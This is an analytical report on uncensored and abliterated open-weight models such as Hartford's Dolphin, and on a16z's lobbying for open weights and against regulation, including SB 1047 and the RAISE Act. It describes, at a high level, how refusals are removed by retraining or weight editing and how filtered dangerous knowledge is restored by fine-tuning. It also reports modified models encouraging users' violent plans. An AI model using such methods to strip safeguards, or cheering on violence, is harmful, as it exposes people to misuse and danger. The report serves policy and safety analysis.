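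Built-in refusals are also a weak barrier. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, and a ready-made uncensored model means they don't have to. Hartford's design therefore gives responsible hosts more freedom, but it also removes a small obstacle for everyone else.

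### Whether the knowledge is already there

Hartford was probably right about the base models he used. Deleting refusals from the training examples adds no chemistry or biology, so the finished model must have learned most of what it knows before that training. However, his changes made that knowledge easier to reach, because a model that answers questions directly is more convenient than one that only continues a passage.

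But a developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model. To do this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the pretraining data, the text from which a base model first learns. They checked each document for suspicious terms, and in one version a small model trained to classify documents reviewed some of the flagged documents. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on biology questions related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

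On the version of the test without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards only after pretraining. Hartford's claim is therefore not true of every base model.

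Filtering has limits that matter for the kinds of question 404 Media asked. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Writing racist text or encouraging self-harm doesn't require rare technical knowledge. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, although a person who already has the right document may not need much help from a model.

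It is also unclear how long the protection would last against a determined opponent. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others. But further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, and cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model.

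Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting that data could be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

A newer method may make filtered knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested it on medical knowledge, which they both filtered out and actively suppressed during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text after this treatment as after filtering alone. The model was very small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the most capable ones.

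*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, which makes harmful material harder to separate from useful material. Developers also tend not to publish how much data they filtered, so outsiders have difficulty judging what a particular base model has never learned.

### How many models, and who uses them

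Modified models have become common, but the counts depend heavily on the definition. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of modified models on Hugging Face by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These repositories made up less than half a percent of the site's models, and one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The download figures include repeated downloads by the same person.

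Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, but they included models that nobody had trained to refuse. Their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral's ordinary base model. About three quarters of the total were compressed models. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many developers deliberately removed safeguards.

WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration suppresses refusals by editing a model's weights, without the retraining that Hartford used. According to 10a Labs, developers published about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic automated abliteration in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards.

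Hartford's models remained unusually popular with application developers. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and 30% of them relied on the Dolphin family. The researchers attributed this mainly to Ollama, the program for running models at home, which made Dolphin available through a single command, so convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

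It is harder to establish what these applications do. 10a Labs used GPT-5, without a human check, to classify 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Two security professionals working with Lin reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and considered most of them benign. They classed 14, or 6%, as built for malicious services, and all 14 were for sexual role play or storytelling, much of which is legal for adults. The two samples differ in size and date, and neither percentage measures the rate of crime.

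Criminal intent is clearer in other cases. 10a Labs describes a GitHub developer who offered a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both based on a Dolphin model. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models, some with advice on building substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. WYSU reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. These cases show that people seek out the models for harmful purposes, but none shows that a model made a completed crime possible.

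The evidence of legitimate uses is also mostly anecdotal. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said police might use them to simulate possible attacks. Private use, whether legitimate or criminal, leaves no public record.

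### The risk they add

An uncensored model matters most if it gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but they concluded that it did not substantially advance what was available.

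Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing how much the company's Beam model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither model helped materially. But the trial had few participants and one outlier, and it covered only one virus.

Both companies were assessing models they wanted to release, and neither tested Hartford's. If every developer used their method and compared a new model only with the best open model already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any release appearing dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update on safeguards, open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Removing the refusals from a current model could therefore matter much more than it did in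 2023, especially for hacking.

The Dolphin models that 404 Media tried probably gave a would-be attacker little that an ordinary search could not. For a person in crisis, new information may not be the main danger. Hunter was more worried by how some modified models cheerfully encouraged a user's violent plans, which could draw an isolated person further in. Unlike a web page, such a model can respond to hesitation with encouragement. This risk was closer to what 404 Media had found, and tests of technical knowledge do not measure it.

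### Hartford since 2023

Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a reply to his essay and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He remarked there that both sides had some validity, but that his argument was stronger "and, of course, correct". He doesn't seem to have withdrawn it since.

His work has become more commercial. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned Hartford to make a special version of a Mistral model. Venice says the model refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people have since made 73 copies or conversions of it. The arrangement fits Hartford's view that the host should choose the rules, but it fits less well with his 2023 statement that easily accessible public services should resist dangerous questions, since Venice advertises the lack of refusals as a feature.

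In an undated investor pitch, a company called Dolphin Network claims more than 4.7 million monthly downloads and over 90 open-weight models. In May 2026, Hartford's blog, now called Quixi AI, still introduced him as the creator of Dolphin, though the latest project he had posted there was a programming language.

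## a16z's campaign for open weights and against AI regulation

Between its first two rounds of grants, a16z asked the White House and the Senate not to restrict open models. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the case at a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he dismissed warnings of human extinction as speculation without data. He argued that open code is safer because many people can search it for flaws, and that heavy regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few large corporations that can afford to comply. He added that academics need open models because they cannot pay to train large ones, and that China would gain a military and economic advantage if the United States slowed down.

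The argument about academics has held up best. For example, researchers need a model's weights to study how fine-tuning or compression weakens its refusals.

Whether regulation favours large corporations, an effect usually called regulatory capture, depends on the rule. Casado objected to AI licensing, which could shut out small developers if everyone needed a licence. His colleague Ben Horowitz went further in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), calling parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, including its treatment of open source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". But a rule that applies only to the largest developers puts no burden on their smaller rivals.

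Casado's warning about China looks partly right. By July 2026, Chinese developers dominated open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But the United States had not restricted open weights in the meantime, so such restrictions can't explain the change. a16z also adapted the warning to its audience. Its submission to a House of Lords inquiry, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, uses much of the same passage on China, with the United Kingdom in place of the United States.

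### The claim that the black box was solved

Casado based his security argument on ordinary software, where anyone who can read the source code can find a mistake and propose a fix. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read in that way. Casado answered this objection in one sentence, writing that recent advances "have now solved this problem" of black-box models.

a16z had already made the claim in a letter to Biden, which it posted online on 3 November 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen were among the signatories. The firm repeated the claim in its evidence to the Lords, which it submitted after the letter and before the inquiry's report of February 2024. In both documents the wording was that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

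a16z did not name the advances. *EIS XIII*, a critical essay on Anthropic's interpretability research, suggested that enthusiasm for that research had led to the claim. In October 2023 Anthropic had broken down the activity of a very small model into patterns that people could partly interpret. But a commenter on the essay replied that Anthropic's team had never described the problem as solved.

Publishing the weights does not solve it either. The program turns a question into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer, and passes the results through many more layers until it has a probability for each possible next word. A person with an open model can record every number along the way, but the numbers have no labels, and a single weight can affect answers on many unrelated subjects. The code that runs Llama 2 can be under a thousand lines long, and a reviewer could check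 all of it without learning whether the model will help someone write malware.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book on the dangers of advanced AI, compares this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could explain what each number in the program meant because they had put it there for a purpose.

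The same page describes what interpretability researchers could do by the end of 2024. Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which kinds of text produced strong activity at each point inside Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. A second model then summarised the patterns in English. When the researchers asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it chose 9.11. Some of the most active points were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 if both are dates. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. The experiment supports Casado's point that researchers need open models, but it took considerable ingenuity to correct one mistake in arithmetic, and it did not explain how the model works in general.

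### How people responded to the claim

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Carmack said the claim was clearly incorrect and that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also conceded, when pressed, that the claim was untrue.

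Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that they knew of no attempt by a16z or any signatory to correct the record with the American or British government. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose a16z because they want a halt to the development of superhuman AI, but Casado's statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website still contains the sentence.

The black-box claim does not seem to have persuaded the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), which published its report on 2 February. According to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the industry association techUK, the committee wanted a "nuanced approach" to open and closed models and a rapid government review of their security implications. It also wanted new rules to support competition, which was closer to a16z's position. None of these recommendations relies on the black-box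 claim, and a security review would be less urgent if it were true.

Interpretability has advanced since 2023 but remains far from what a16z described. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists many problems researchers must solve to realise much of the field's practical benefit. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so his team was moving towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team had made more progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

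### California's SB 1047

a16z's next large campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for severe dangers and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed.

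a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill publicly. Wiener replied to both on 1 July, objecting that they had misdescribed it. One disputed claim was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. The bill then carried a penalty for perjury, which would have applied to developers who lied to the state about their safety measures, and the legislature later removed it.

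a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener on 2 August. He called the thresholds arbitrary and shifting and argued that more startups would cross them as training became more expensive.

The final bill covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for it only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the limits on operations. But the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation, so Ramaswamy's complaint was stronger for fast-growing AI companies than for hobbyists.

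The grantees were far below these limits. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations in training as 6 × parameters × tokens. Teknium's OpenHermes 2 had about 7 billion parameters and 900,000 training examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the training went through them four times, the total would be 1.8 billion tokens and about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the limit for fine-tuning. TheBloke's compression involved no such training, and vLLM and text-generation-webui are programs for running models.

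The bill could still have affected such developers indirectly. If Meta had released a covered model and Hartford had spent $50,000 removing its refusals, Meta would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care against disasters caused by the altered version, and might therefore have chosen not to publish the weights. For the grantees, this was the best argument against SB 1047, since most of the fine-tuners started from a large company's base model. But it concerned future models, as Meta's largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than two fifths of the limit.

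Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as a16z had wanted, but his reasons differed somewhat from the firm's. He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A law written to meet that objection could have applied to more small developers than SB 1047.

The computer scientist Dawn Song took a position between Wiener's and a16z's. In Fortune (2024), she criticised rushed, ad hoc proposals made without considering their side effects, but she also wanted more transparency about how developers design models and better monitoring of harm after release. Casado was by then "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy under Donald Trump.

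### The RAISE Act and Leading the Future

Later state laws imposed lighter requirements on developers than SB 1047 would have. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A hobbyist working with a grant will not reach that threshold, and Nous Research's $1.5 billion valuation does not put it over, because the threshold is based on revenue. Meta exceeds it, so the act could still affect a supplier of base models, but publishing a safety framework is a much smaller burden than being held responsible for every altered copy.

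The act nevertheless became a target for Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Horowitz and his co-founder Marc Andreessen gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

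Their biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an ally. The campaign is difficult to explain as a defence of small open source developers, since the RAISE Act did not apply to them. a16z invests in many fast-growing companies, so it has its own reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty state ones.

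Voters seem to have become less receptive during the year. A few days before the November elections, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, then lost despite $4.8 million in spending by two committees linked to Leading the Future, the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

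These results are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI regulation. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those backed by the pro-safeguards side, so the party's poor showing overall may explain much of the outcome. Win rates are no better a guide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that cryptocurrency committees improved their record by giving small sums to candidates who were certain to win. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

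### The July 2026 letter on open weights

a16z had more company when it returned to open models in particular. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, a16z among them, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools.

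The letter repeated much of Casado's case, but not his 2023 claim that open source is "inherently secure". Nor did it claim that anyone had solved AI's black box problem. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

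The signatories also defended distillation, or training one model on another's output, as Jon Durbin and Teknium had done with GPT-4. They distinguished this from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which they thought the law should address separately.

By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI had signed within days. OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposed to open models. Anthropic was then the only leading AI company that had declined to sign.

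Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or keep the Chinese government from building powerful models in secret. He instead proposed stopping sales of advanced chips to China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

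Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

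In the *Techdirt* article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) rejected the distinction and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. That accusation goes too far, since Amodei endorsed proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. But a mandatory test could delay or prevent the release of the most capable open models, and independent developers would then have to build on weaker ones. Anthropic also sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public, so it stood to gain from fewer free competitors.

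### a16z's interests and the grants

a16z has at least as clear an interest on the other side. In a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the federal government, the firm described itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". It led an investment of about $415 million in Mistral, the French developer of open models, which the companies announced within a week of Casado's Senate statement. It later invested in the companies behind Chatbot Arena and vLLM.

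a16z's other startups also benefit from open weights. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) points out that most startups cannot afford to train a very large model from scratch. If governments restricted open weights, these companies would need more money to build the same products, and investors would have fewer chances to sell their shares at a profit. But a16z has also invested in OpenAI, so open models do not always serve its interests.

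At the outset, in September 2023, Clark predicted that the grants would help a16z present itself as being on the side of the "little guy" in coming debates about who controls AI. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he was not a neutral observer, but it was a good prediction. a16z now calls the startups it wants federal policy to favour "Little Tech".

There is less evidence that the firm used the grantees in its lobbying. Casado's Senate statement does not mention the program. Hartford described only one condition, which concerned whether he should thank a16z, and neither he nor the other recipients who confirmed their grants have reported being asked for political support. But at least six organisations with roots in the funded projects signed the July 2026 letter: Arena, Inferact, LMSYS, Nous Research, Open WebUI and SkyPilot. Only Arena was among the original 25. The six make up about 2% of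 the signatories listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and all had their own reasons to want open models to stay available.

a16z certainly considered the wider campaign a success. In August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, described a move in Washington from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", with open source at the centre of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They attributed the change partly to China's rapid progress. That was probably a stronger influence on officials than a few small grants to developers.
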